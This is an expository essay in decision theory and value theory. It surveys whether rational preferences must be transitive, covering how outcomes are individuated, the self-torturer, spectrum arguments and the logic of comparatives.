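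Hypothetical comparisons can affect choices between menus. Suppose a friend asks Maurice which offer he would like to receive, "home or Rome" or "home or mountaineering". He knows he would stay home if offered Rome and go climbing if offered mountaineering, so he seems to be choosing between H(R) and M. If he prefers H(R), he should ask for the offer with Rome. But he may think that passing up the mountains by asking for Rome is cowardly too. If so, he would be getting a worse outcome than H(R), and he could ask for the other offer without violating transitivity. His hypothetical preference limits what he can ask for only if he doesn't mind avoiding the mountains in this indirect way, and we would have to ask him separately whether he minds.

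### Preferences between complete histories

All this assumes that Maurice can compare the outcomes, which is harder to believe if each outcome is a complete history. In the discussion below *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist objected that outside science fiction nobody chooses between two complete accounts of the rest of their life. Such a choice would be very hard, because people have no immediate sense of preferring one whole life to another. They would have to work out a preference from how they feel about particular events in each life.

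fbacus replied that we can treat any ordinary decision as a choice between probability distributions over histories, grouped so as to leave out details that make no difference to the agent. fbacus is indifferent between getting $100 with one distant past and getting $100 with another, and finds this as easy to recognise as the preference for $100 over $10. If the groups record everything the agent cares about, they are what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls final outcomes. To compare H(R) with M, Maurice doesn't have to imagine the rest of his life in detail.

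Grouping histories like this works only if indifference is transitive. Suppose an agent is indifferent between each history in a long series and the next but prefers the last to the first, like the coffee drinker who can't taste a difference of one lump. Such a series can't be sorted into groups of equally good histories. fbacus's own example avoids the problem because no number of changes to the distant past would matter to someone whose present stayed the same.

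The reply is less convincing for lives that differ in many important ways, such as in work, children and health. nostalgebraist is probably right that people would have to construct their preferences between such lives. But constructed preferences can still violate transitivity, depending on how people construct them. Someone who scores every event and adds up the scores will never get a cycle, but someone who goes by whichever difference between two lives stands out most may get one, as the academic did when she compared contracts by rank and pay. So transitivity does constrain preferences between histories, even constructed ones, although nostalgebraist thought that rationality requires very little of them.

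### Attitudes and the evidence for them

A person may also have no view about a hypothetical comparison. If Maurice has never thought about H(R) and M, then he doesn't prefer H(R), and strictly speaking he violates transitivity. Many philosophers would not call him irrational for this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they think rationality constrains the judgements people make but doesn't require them to make any particular judgement. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey and require only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the agent could fill in any missing preferences without violating transitivity or any other requirement.

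Maurice meets this weaker standard if he has no view about H(R) and M, because he could come to prefer H(R). He fails it if he prefers M, or if he has considered the matter and is indifferent. If we tag the options fully, someone with no attitudes beyond the choices themselves always has extendible preferences, whatever those choices are, and so meets the standard. Transitivity therefore demands more of people who have more opinions about what they would prefer.

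If theorists may fill in the missing preferences themselves, and may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any behaviour satisfies the axioms, as it did with the tags. Buchak adds that each way of filling in the preferences gives the agent different desires, and may give different beliefs too, and that we would have no grounds for choosing one way over another. In Herb's case there would be 90 rankings to choose from, even without indifference. Most philosophers therefore want to limit either how finely theorists can divide outcomes or which hypothetical preferences they can attribute to people.

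Dreier's rule leaves both matters to the agent, so anyone who applies it has to know a good deal about the agent's psychology. Buchak adds that people need to know their own minds well enough to guide their decisions by such a rule. Someone who sees Maurice turn down Rome one weekend and go climbing the next cannot tell whether his preferences are transitive. They would have to ask him whether he would rather have gone climbing on the weekend he stayed at home.

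## Limits on how finely outcomes may be divided

We can restrict redescription instead of asking Maurice and Herb about choices that nobody can face. An agent may then divide an outcome into two only on the basis of certain kinds of difference, and a cycle that depends on any other kind remains a cycle. The main difficulty is deciding which kinds qualify.

Herb is the obvious test case for the restriction. His preferences among car shares are cyclic because of how he feels about each pairing. If he may count Fiat as a different outcome depending on which share he turned down, it is hard to see whom the restriction would stop from explaining away a cycle in this way.

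Filipović adds a borderline case, a second version of Maurice, who ranks home, Rome and the mountains in the usual circle, but not out of cowardice. If he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he thinks it would be silly to turn down a mountain and then watch mountains on television. He wouldn't watch anything about Rome, so he wouldn't feel silly staying at home after turning down Rome. He wants to count staying at home feeling silly and staying at home not feeling silly as different outcomes. His reason is weaker than cowardice, but it makes more sense than Herb's.

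### Broome's two versions

Broome calls a difference between two outcomes a justifier if it makes a preference between them rational. He proposed two restrictions based on this idea. Under his principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ by a justifier. His requirement of indifference allows theorists to divide outcomes as finely as they like, but rationality then requires an agent to be indifferent between two outcomes if and only if they do not differ by a justifier.

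Suppose the share Herb turned down is not a justifier. Under the principle of individuation, a Fiat share is the same outcome whatever the alternative was, so Herb's preferences form the original cycle. Under the requirement of indifference, the two Fiat outcomes can be distinct, with one at the top of his ranking and one at the bottom. Transitivity then requires him to prefer the first to the second, which the requirement of indifference forbids. Herb is therefore irrational under both rules, which is why Broome thinks they are equivalent. Filipović quotes Broome as writing that a justifier "is simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference".

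The match is exact only if indifference is transitive too. Suppose we split all three shares according to the alternative, which gives six outcomes. Herb is indifferent between the two versions of each share, as the requirement demands, and also in every other comparison he could never face. He then has only three strict preferences, one for each choice, and no outcome appears in more than one of them, so he satisfies transitivity of strict preference. He still violates the textbook version, which covers weak preference. Under that version, if he prefers something to one Renault outcome, he must also prefer it to the other, and three substitutions of this kind make his preferences circular again. Under the principle of individuation he violates both versions, because the principle merges the two outcomes for each share before we look at his preferences.

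### Why a moderate Humean cannot accept either version

A moderate Humean requires only that a person's preferences be consistent with one another. Herb's preference for one Fiat outcome over the other is consistent with the rest of his preferences, and given his choices, he must have it for them to be transitive. The requirement of indifference still rules it out. Broome writes, in a passage Mamou quotes, that a Humean cannot let rationality "deny a person the right to prefer anything to anything else" if the preference is consistent with her others.

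Nobody can apply the principle of individuation without knowing which preferences are rational, although it looks more innocent because it seems to be a rule for labelling outcomes. Before we can treat Herb's two Fiat outcomes as one, we must decide that it would be irrational to prefer either to the other. A Humean who accepts the principle therefore accepts a judgment about whether a single preference is rational. If she rejects both versions, any pattern of choices is permissible, and Broome concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

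In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome also allows the moderate Humean a rule about means and ends. If you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and have no intrinsic preference between the actions, you cannot rationally prefer the other action. This rule would count against an investor who cared only about returns but bought the share he expected to do worse. But it exempts anyone with an intrinsic preference between the actions, such as hating to buy Fiat instead of Volkswagen.

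### Differences that make an outcome better or worse

According to Filipović, Broome counts a difference as a justifier if and only if it changes how good the outcome is. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after refusing a mountain trip, then staying at home is worse in that case, and the original Maurice may treat it as a different outcome from staying at home in other cases. It isn't enough for Maurice to think that it is cowardly.

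The test is harder to apply to the documentary. In another example, Broome refuses to split an outcome just because different comparisons bring different considerations to mind. Filipović guesses from this that Broome would also reject the split between feeling silly and not feeling silly, but isn't at all sure, and counts this uncertainty against the theory. Whether Maurice may distinguish the two weekends depends on whether the silliness makes one of them worse. Filipović argues that we can't find out whether it does without already knowing whether Maurice is right to distinguish them.

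He also thinks either answer causes trouble. If feeling silly is a justifier, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen might be one too, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative. Broome would then need a list of feelings that rational people may act on. If feeling silly is not a justifier, Maurice can ask why he should care about being rational in this sense, when that would mean ignoring something that matters to him.

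Broome can answer part of this objection. A weekend spent feeling silly is less pleasant than one without that feeling, and this plausibly makes it worse even if the feeling is unreasonable. Filipović's Herb hates the *idea* of investing in Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. If the hatred fades once he owns the shares, it affects his choice but not the outcome. So Broome could count the feeling as part of the outcome in the documentary case but not in Herb's. He would not need a list of permitted feelings, because he could ask whether the feeling is part of what happens after the choice.

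Suppose Herb would be miserable for years if he bought Fiat shares instead of Volkswagen shares. Owning Fiat after turning down Volkswagen would then be worse for him than owning Fiat otherwise, so under the test he may count them as two outcomes. That is probably right, since anyone has a reason to avoid years of misery. But it means that a strong and lasting enough feeling can justify almost any cycle of preferences, however silly the cause of the feeling.

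Broome holds that Maurice should care because "better than" is transitive as a matter of logic, so preferences that follow goodness can't form a cycle. Filipović replies that logic usually governs what we should believe, not what we should choose. He also doubts that the transitivity of goodness is as secure as the law of non-contradiction.

### Gustafsson's principle

*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a principle closely related to Broome's. Under Gustafsson's Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, two final outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

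The two principles differ when outcomes are hard to compare. Jean-Paul Sartre described a man who had to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. Such a man may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, which Gustafsson calls a preferential gap. If some outcomes differ so much in kind that rationality requires a gap, then no preference between them is rational, and Broome's principle absurdly treats them as a single outcome. Gustafsson's principle treats them as distinct, because rationality doesn't require indifference between them. The difference matters less within his own theory, because he argues that rational preferences are complete. If rationality never permits a gap, the two principles merge exactly the same outcomes.

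Gustafsson applies the principle to the original Maurice, who he thinks may care about being a coward but not about which alternative he refused. Maurice must therefore be indifferent between staying at home having refused Rome and staying at home without being a coward, and the principle treats these as one outcome. This outcome can appear in more than one choice, unlike a tagged outcome.

Under the principle, outcomes can also differ in how they came about. Gustafsson discusses a case from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Her preference violates expected utility theory if the only outcomes are "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat", because on that theory a gamble between two equally good outcomes is no better than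 either of them. Gustafsson replies that if the mother's preference is rational, Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes.

We can use the principle to decide which outcomes are distinct only if we have already judged which preferences are rational. Gustafsson makes some of these judgements himself, arguing, for example, that it is irrational to care for its own sake about sticking to a plan, because merely having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it. He acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. He would presumably say that it is irrational for Herb, like Maurice, to care about the rejected alternative as such, so Herb's preferences are still cyclic. We can't use the principle to decide whether caring about the silliness of the documentary is more like caring about cowardice or more like caring about an old plan.

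### Does the principle make identity intransitive?

Gustafsson considers an objection that his principle breaks the rule that if X is the same thing as Y, and Y is the same thing as Z, then X is the same thing as Z. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar, so rationality arguably requires her to be indifferent between cups that differ by one lump. The principle then seems to make one lump the same outcome as two, and two lumps the same outcome as three. But she may rationally prefer three lumps to one, so one lump and three lumps are different outcomes.

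Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell the cups apart indirectly. She can tell one lump from two by comparing each with three, because one lump tastes different from three and two lumps don't. In the same way, she can tell two lumps from three by comparing each with one. She therefore need not be indifferent between neighbouring cups, and the principle keeps all three outcomes separate.

This answer also works for longer series of cups. Suppose we list, for each cup, the cups she can tell apart from it, and treat two cups as the same if and only if they have the same list. If cup X has the same list as Y, and Y has the same list as Z, then X has the same list as Z. Sameness defined in this way is therefore transitive however good or bad her palate is.

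The drawback is that very fine differences now count. The principle has to allow the drinker not to be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, although they taste the same to her and she cares only about taste. This drawback seems small, but the principle was meant to stop people from drawing pointless distinctions, and it now permits one.

### Leaving the description to the agent

Mamou thinks decision theory shouldn't contain any such restriction. He starts from what he calls the relevance claim, that anyone who describes a decision problem assumes the description includes everything the agent cares about in making the decision. In a textbook example, someone bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and the outcomes are amounts of money. Whoever describes the problem this way assumes that she doesn't also enjoy looking at balls of a particular colour. If she did, the outcomes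 would have to include that too.

He gives two arguments for the claim. First, nobody has a reason to follow advice based on a description that leaves out something important to them. Second, if we didn't assume the description was complete, an agent could answer every charge of inconsistency by saying that the description left something out.

On this view, Maurice cannot defend himself by switching between descriptions. If the three coarse outcomes include everything he cares about, his preferences are cyclic and he is irrational. If it takes four outcomes to capture what he cares about, his preferences are transitive and he is rational. Mamou wants a separate theory of representation to choose between the two descriptions, but nobody has yet worked one out. Such a theory would start from the agent's attitudes, stated in ordinary language, and determine which formal descriptions of them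 are admissible.

One of Mamou's examples is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. But if they are told instead that 400 people will die under the first programme, most prefer the gamble. Theorists usually call this inconsistent because the numbers are the same in both descriptions. He points out that this judgement assumes "being saved" and "not dying" are the same outcome for the people choosing, which consistency axioms can't establish.

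He wants to keep the two theories separate so that we can distinguish two kinds of mistake. Someone may know what matters to her and then reason badly, or she may reason well from a description that leaves something out. Decision theory can sometimes identify superfluous details, such as a room temperature that will be the same whatever she does, but it can never show that the description is missing something she cares about.

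If Mamou is right, Broome's argument doesn't refute moderate Humeanism as a view about preferences over outcomes that have already been described. But the problem seems to remain at the earlier stage, where we choose the description, and Mamou admits that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed there. A theory of representation must either accept whatever agents care about or imply that some of them care about things they shouldn't, and Broome's argument was about that choice.

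Filipović illustrates the point with Herb, whose description of everything relevant to him would contain two Fiat outcomes. Maurice, in the documentary example, has two home outcomes for the same reason. If the theory of representation were used to reject either distinction, that theory alone would determine how outcomes are divided, contrary to the assumption that the agent decides what is relevant.

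### Properties and folk psychology

Philip Pettit also thinks decision theory is incomplete, but he looks for the missing part in psychology. In Mamou's account of Pettit's *Decision theory and folk psychology* (1991), people want a prospect because of the properties it would have. For example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend time with him. Going attracts him because of one property and puts him off because of another. Decision theory starts from John's attitude to the evening as a whole and doesn't explain when two evenings count as the same outcome. Pettit thinks this should depend on the properties that matter in folk psychology, our everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

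Pettit's view might give the intuitive verdict on both test cases. Everyone understands not wanting to feel silly, so folk psychology can easily distinguish Maurice's two weekends at home. It is much harder to understand why anyone would want to avoid a Fiat share just because the alternative was Volkswagen. Unless Herb can say more, we may doubt that he has described his desire correctly. But doubting that he has the desire is different from calling it irrational. If he convinced us that he had it, Pettit's view would seem to give us no further reason to treat the two outcomes as the same.

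Mamou agrees with Pettit that decision theory is incomplete but finds no clear argument for using folk psychology to complete it. Filipović notes that Pettit concludes that decision theory is neither autonomous nor practical, which makes Pettit's view an unlikely source of rules for rational choice.

Roberto Fumagalli's *On the Individuation of Choice Options* (2020) discusses the emptiness argument under the name "trivialization challenge". Filipović sees few differences between Fumagalli's answers and Broome's or Mamou's, as far as rational choice is concerned. If Filipović is right, Fumagalli must either restrict what Herb may care about or let him count Fiat as two outcomes.

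### Filipović's dilemma

Filipović thinks any restriction will run into trouble, whether it comes from the agent or from outside.

If the agent's interests determine which differences between outcomes count, the same interests both divide the outcomes and rank them. The reason behind a cycle is then usually enough to justify a finer division that removes it. Such a rule might exclude something, but Filipović thinks it would exclude very little.

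A stricter rule could ban purely relational differences, such as "offered next to Volkswagen". Filipović replies with another version of Herb, who thinks shares in Italian carmakers will do worse than shares in German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War. This belief is supposed to give Herb a non-relational reason for splitting the Fiat outcome.

The example doesn't quite work. If Herb expects Fiat to do badly, he should expect this whichever share he turns down, so his belief gives him no reason to treat buying Fiat as two different outcomes. A Humean can also criticise the belief, since Hume allowed that a passion could be unreasonable when it rested on a false judgement. The example would work if Herb felt humiliated when he bought an Italian share after turning down a German one, but not after turning down a French one. He would then have a reason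 with the same structure as Maurice's fear of being a coward, and a ban on purely relational differences would not exclude it.

If the restriction comes from outside, it can exclude Herb, but it needs a theory of what is worth caring about, which consistency axioms can't provide. Filipović adds that such a theory will depend on context. Whether staying at home is cowardly, and whether cowardice matters, varies between cultures. Two people could therefore have the same preferences over the same options, for the same reasons, and only one might be rational.

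Filipović also thinks transitivity loses some of its appeal when it is required under the correct description of outcomes. That requirement is much less obvious than the simple claim that preferences should be transitive, especially if the correct description ignores something an agent cares about. Following the requirement would then make her do worse by her own standards. Filipović doesn't see why anyone should change their preferences for the sake of a simple and elegant theory, which a theorist might offer as a reason to accept transitivity.

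The dependence on context is less troubling than he suggests. A rule can apply to everyone and still give different verdicts when the facts differ, and whether an act is cowardly is one of those facts. The need for an outside theory is a more serious problem, though Broome accepts it because he has already given up Humeanism. Relying on such a theory defeats the purpose of anyone who hoped to define rationality without deciding what people should want.

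### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović proposes not dividing outcomes according to the alternatives. An outcome should be something that a person can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of what else was on offer. Staying at home is then one outcome, and Maurice's thoughts about cowardice are part of his reasons for ranking it where he does. In an example that Filipović borrows from Dreier, $100 that someone stole and $100 that someone received as a gift are still different outcomes, because the difference doesn't depend on what the alternatives were.

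When transitivity applies to coarse outcomes, it has plenty of content and concerns choices that people can face. But both versions of Maurice then violate it, and Filipović doesn't think they are irrational, so he gives up transitivity as a universal requirement. Some rules of rationality would apply only in certain domains, as in the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's theory of ecological rationality. That theory judges a method of choosing by how well it performs in a given environment, on measures such as accuracy, frugality and efficiency.

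To show how Maurice might choose, Filipović supposes that Maurice finds all three weekends acceptable and takes the first acceptable one he considers, which is close to what Herbert Simon called satisficing. Maurice then reaches a decision without going round in a circle, but he does so by ignoring his preferences. If he considers home before the mountains, he stays at home, although he prefers the mountains and thinks staying is cowardly. The rule explains how someone with cyclic preferences can make a choice, but not what purpose those preferences serve.

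The proposal handles the documentary well, because nobody has to decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason to split an outcome. Herb's case is harder. Filipović suggests that people may rationally have intransitive preferences when they rank options by two or more characteristics that matter in some comparisons and not in others. If Herb cares only about returns, he doesn't meet this condition, and we can still call him irrational. But if he also cares about which share he rejected, he seems to be ranking by a second characteristic. To exclude it, we would again need a view about what is worth caring about, this time to decide where transitivity applies. Filipović says that matching methods of choice to environments is far from complete.

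It may also be hard to include a person's history in the description of an outcome while excluding the alternatives. Suppose Maurice refuses a mountaineering trip on Friday and must choose between home and Rome on Saturday. By Saturday his refusal is part of his history, like the theft of the $100, so a coarse description could apparently include it. But when he made the choice on Friday, the refusal was only a fact about the alternative, so the description had to leave it out.

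The proposal also affects other axioms of expected utility theory that theorists defend by dividing outcomes more finely. These include independence, which roughly requires that a preference between two gambles not depend on a part they have in common. Filipović accepts that these axioms face the same problem. He considers weakening all of them, but thinks the resulting theory would have very little content, so he would rather give up the idea that a few consistency axioms can define rationality in every domain.

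## Cycles that remain when everything is described

A finer description removes Maurice's cycle because staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Other cycles come from the rule that the agent uses to compare the options' features. More detail doesn't remove these cycles, because each option has the same features whatever the alternative is.

Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, recounts an example of this kind by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who imagines looking for a flat. Flat A has 40 square metres, a view of a garden and a five-minute commute. Flat B has 70 square metres, a view of a skyline, a lake and woods, and an hour's commute. Flat C has 100 square metres, a view of a brick wall and a half-hour commute. If the best flat on each attribute gets 3 points and the worst gets 1, the scores are:

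| Flat | Commute | View | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a flat hunter prefers whichever of two flats is better on more attributes. B beats A on view and size, C beats B on commute and size, and A beats C on commute and view. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A.

The commute from A takes five minutes whether she turned down B or C. She would say it makes no difference whether she lives in A having refused B or in A having refused C, so these are the same full state, and her cycle remains. We could still tag each flat with the rejected alternative and rank the two versions of A differently, but that would credit her with a concern she doesn't have.

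The cycle arises because she counts wins and ignores their size. Suppose she instead gave each flat a total value v and preferred the flat with the higher total. Round the circle, the margins would cancel:

[v(A) − v(C)] + [v(C) − v(B)] + [v(B) − v(A)] = 0

Thoma's flat hunter says that in each pair of flats, two advantages outweigh the third. This can't be true of all three pairs if each attribute adds a fixed amount to a flat's value. The three differences in value around the cycle would then have to add up to zero, which three positive numbers cannot do, so she could not have all three preferences. When she counts wins, each flat beats the next by two attributes to one, so each margin is 1 and the three margins add up to 3.

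In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz compares the rule to majority voting, with attributes in place of voters. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter's preferences are transitive, which economists call Condorcet's paradox. Muñoz doesn't recommend the rule for values. Suppose three people would get 10, 0 and 1 units of welfare from apples, and 0, 1 and 2 from cherries. The rule favours cherries because two of the three people do better with them, and it would still favour cherries if the first person got ten million units from apples.

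Rules with a threshold can also produce cycles. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield illustrates this with an invented word, "ertnog". If two things differ in height by at least two inches, the taller is more ertnog. Otherwise, the heavier is. Suppose A is 11 inches tall and weighs 5 pounds, B is 12 inches and 4 pounds, and C is 13 inches and 3 pounds. A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because each is heavier than the next, but C is more ertnog than A because it is two inches taller. The academic who went by rank until the difference in pay became large used a similar rule, and the most serious candidates for a rational cycle have much the same structure.

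### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a medical device that passes an electric current through the body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1000, and the wearer cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. A man whom Quinn calls the self-torturer agrees to wear it. Each week he may turn it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He has the following preferences:

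1. For every setting n from 0 to 999, he prefers n + 1 to n, because he can't feel the difference and would be $10,000 richer.
2. He prefers 0 to 1000, because at 1000 he would be in agony and $10 million would not make up for it.

These preferences form a cycle of 1,001 outcomes. He could have the same preferences if he were picking one setting from a list, so the cycle doesn't depend on his moving through the settings.

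We can add to the description of each setting how the current feels, how much money the self-torturer has, how long he took to get there and which setting he refused, but the cycle remains. Setting 1000 brings the same agony and the same $10 million whether he compares it with 999 or with 0. We could count it as two different outcomes only if he minded having refused one of those settings more than the other, and nothing in the story suggests that he does.

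More detail can still cast doubt on the preferences. Suppose that for each setting there is a sum of money that would exactly compensate him for the pain, and that a dollar is always worth the same to him. The sum is zero at setting 0 and, by the second premise, more than $10 million at setting 1000. It therefore grows by an average of more than $10,000 over each of the thousand steps, so at least one step raises it by more than he earns for taking that step. The first premise is false for that step.

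The self-torturer may be able to tell neighbouring settings apart even if he can't feel the step between them. Quinn lets him try out different settings at the start of each week, so he can compare each neighbour with a third setting, like Gustafsson's coffee drinker. He still has to decide whether avoiding such a difference is worth giving up $10,000. Someone who cares only about how pain feels might say of every step that it isn't, and no further fact about the settings would show that he had left something out.

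### Spectrum arguments

A similar problem arises when we ask which outcomes are better, and not only which ones somebody prefers. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes a series of 26 outcomes from the philosopher Stuart Rachels. Outcome A is one year of excruciating agony. B is 100 years of slightly less intense pain, C is 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than that, and so on to Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. The argument has two premises:

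1. Each outcome after A is worse than the one before it, because the pain is only slightly less intense and lasts a hundred times as long.
2. A is worse than Z, because no amount of mild pain is as bad as a year of agony.

If ≻ now means "is better than", the premises give A ≻ B ≻ … ≻ Z ≻ A.

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, calls such arguments spectrum arguments. Some trade severity against the number of people affected. Kraut describes one about depression in a review of Temkin's 2012 book, also titled *Rethinking the Good*. In the first outcome, ten people are very seriously depressed six days a week. In the next, fifty people are slightly less depressed, five days a week. The numbers keep growing and the depression keeps getting milder, until an enormous number of people feel rather low once a month. Each outcome seems worse than the one before it, yet the first seems worse than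 the last.

Temkin thinks we have to give up something we find very plausible, but he doesn't conclude that transitivity is false. We could instead give up the principle that a slightly smaller harm to many more people is worse, or the principle that no number of trivial harms is as bad as a few terrible ones.

Spectrum arguments resemble the paradox in which a man loses one hair at a time and never becomes bald. Kraut thinks this resemblance doesn't help critics of these arguments, because even if a single hair can make the difference between being bald and not, that is no reason to think that a slight drop in severity can outweigh a huge increase in numbers.

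A case of Muñoz's shows that a cycle can arise without tiny steps or vague words. The first of 100 populations has 10¹¹ people whose quality of life is 100, and each later population has ten times as many people with a quality of life one point lower. The hundredth therefore has 10¹¹⁰ people with a quality of life of 1. Suppose that when average quality differs by 99 points or more, the population with the higher average is better, and that otherwise the one with the higher total is better. Then the hundredth population is better than the fiftieth, the fiftieth is better than the first, and the first is better than the hundredth. The size and quality of each population stay the same throughout. The rule's weakness is its sharp threshold. It ranks the ninety-ninth population above the first but the hundredth below it, because the gap in quality is one point larger.

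### Ways out of the spectrum

Binmore and Voorhoeve (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, show that looser versions of the premises don't force a cycle. Suppose we say only that for every pain there is a slightly weaker pain that would be worse if it lasted long enough. A simple formula can satisfy this:

badness = intensity × years / (years + 1)

A year at intensity 100 has a badness of 50. Three years at intensity 75 are worse, at 56.25, and nine years at intensity 66 are worse still, at 59.4. We can always continue, because the badness of a pain is always below its intensity, so a slightly weaker pain can be worse if it lasts long enough. But a pain of intensity 50 or less never reaches a badness of 50, however long it lasts. The drops in intensity have to shrink, as the steps do in Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, so the series never gets down to mild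 pain. Since one number measures the badness of every pain, there is no cycle.

Rachels's series avoids this problem because it reaches mild pain in 25 steps. Suppose the intensity starts at 100 and falls by 3.9 points at each step, which leaves 2.5 at Z. The formula gives B a badness of about 95 and C a badness of about 92. Anyone who accepts it must therefore say that B is worse than C, although C lasts a hundred times as long and hurts only slightly less. Other formulas give this kind of verdict at different steps, but a defender of transitivity who thinks Z is better than A must deny, for at least one step, that the longer and slightly milder pain is worse.

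Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, thinks we shouldn't trust our judgements about these series. One reason is that nobody knows what it would be like to suffer for 10,000 years, or whether the sufferer would still be the same person. Another, from psychology, is that when two options are similar in one respect, people tend to give that respect too little weight and concentrate on the one in which they differ. Neighbouring outcomes have similar intensities, so people concentrate on duration. When they compare A with Z, they attend mostly to the huge difference in intensity. This would explain why people's judgements form a cycle without implying that they are all true.

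Temkin replies by asking whether Voorhoeve would choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597. Voorhoeve answers that a series which doubled the duration for each point of intensity would end up longer than the age of the universe. A series that fits into a human life needs bigger steps, and it is easier to believe that we have misjudged one of those. Voorhoeve says that at least one judgement is suspect, but doesn't say which. The same psychology might explain some of the self-torturer's preferences, but his outcomes fit into a human life even though his steps are very small.

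Voorhoeve does think that a finer description can remove the cycle when different people suffer the harms. Suppose we can save one person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment or several billion people from a very slight one. On the view he describes, a person's claim to help is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The claims of the billions are relevant when they compete with those of the 10,000, but not when they compete with the dying person's. If we treat these as two outcomes, the ranking is:

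billions (relevant) ≻ 10,000 ≻ one life ≻ billions (not relevant)

This ranking has the same form as Maurice's ranking of four outcomes, and it is transitive. But the billions get the same benefit in both of their outcomes. Treating these as two different outcomes is reasonable if letting someone die for the sake of trivial benefits is disrespectful and the disrespect makes the outcome worse, as cowardice does for Maurice. If "not relevant" means only that the billions lose the comparison, it is just another tag and does not justify the division.

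Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, raises a related doubt about Temkin's own explanation that different factors matter in different comparisons. Persson argues that in a series of pains or pleasures, the relevant factors are intensity and duration throughout. Only one person suffers in Rachels's series, so nobody's claim becomes irrelevant.

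### The logic of "better than"

Many philosophers, including Broome, think no example could show that "better than" is intransitive, because they take its transitivity to be a matter of logic. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome describes betterness as the comparative of goodness, just as being redder is the comparative of being red, and treats it as having the same structure as other comparatives. If all comparatives are transitive, then so is "better than", whatever we think about examples involving pain.

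Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend the general claim that comparatives are transitive. They borrow an example in which John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is "glofer" than Fred. We know that John is "glofer" than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. They also point out that it sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert.

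Dorr and colleagues discuss a stipulated use of "more westerly" on which Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York than Istanbul, and Istanbul than Tokyo. They say this is not a genuine comparative, because its meaning doesn't come from combining a meaning of "westerly" with the usual meaning of "more". By the same reasoning, "more ertnog than", which looks like a counterexample, is only a name for Handfield's rule, and things aren't ertnog to any degree.

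This answer preserves the logic of comparatives, but it leaves open whether we should choose by a rule like Handfield's. Suppose someone weighs everything that matters about each pair of flats and ends up with a cycle. She may be logically barred from calling the winner of each pair "better", but she can give up the word and still ask why she shouldn't choose the winner.

Kraut doubts that the logical claim is secure even for "better". He imagines a league in which team A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because of its strategy. Someone might reasonably think that the team that always wins is the better of the two. Kraut suggests that we expect "better than" to be transitive because we assume that the same standards apply with the same force in every comparison. He doesn't doubt the rule that if A is better than B then B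 isn't better than A, since both halves concern the same pair. The league example is inconclusive, because we could say that C beats A without being the better team.

Getting from betterness to preference also takes a further step. Dorr and colleagues extend their claim to phrases like "like at least as much". If preferring one thing to another just means liking it more, cyclic preferences are impossible, which is close to what Sobel concluded about valuations. If preferring is something else, we need a separate principle that a rational person prefers what is better or what they like more, and a defender of the self-torturer can reject that principle.

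### Fixed values and changing values

Temkin instead thinks transitivity seems obvious because we take for granted what he calls the Internal Aspects View, on which how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. We could then rank outcomes by scoring each one separately, and A's score would be the same whether we compared it with B or with C. On the opposing Essentially Comparative View, an outcome's value can depend on the alternatives. Temkin finds both views plausible and thinks transitivity may fail if the second is right.

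Muñoz objects that the Internal Aspects View doesn't entail transitivity. The argument from scores to transitivity needs three assumptions:

- One outcome is better than another if and only if its value is higher.
- An outcome has the same value whatever we compare it with.
- Values can be ranked like numbers on a line.

Together, these entail transitivity, because "greater than" is transitive on numbers. But Muñoz thinks only the first two belong to the Internal Aspects View, and a cycle can satisfy both. The value of flat A could be the list (3, 2, 1), which stays the same whether the alternative is B or C. But if one value is higher than another when it wins on more attributes, the values of the three flats form a cycle.

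Temkin's explanation therefore depends on the assumption that everything good or bad about an outcome combines into a single quantity. Muñoz asks whether a rule for combining values could differ enough from addition to allow cycles without being as implausible as majority rule, and he offers the rule about populations as a candidate. He doesn't claim that the single-quantity assumption is false.

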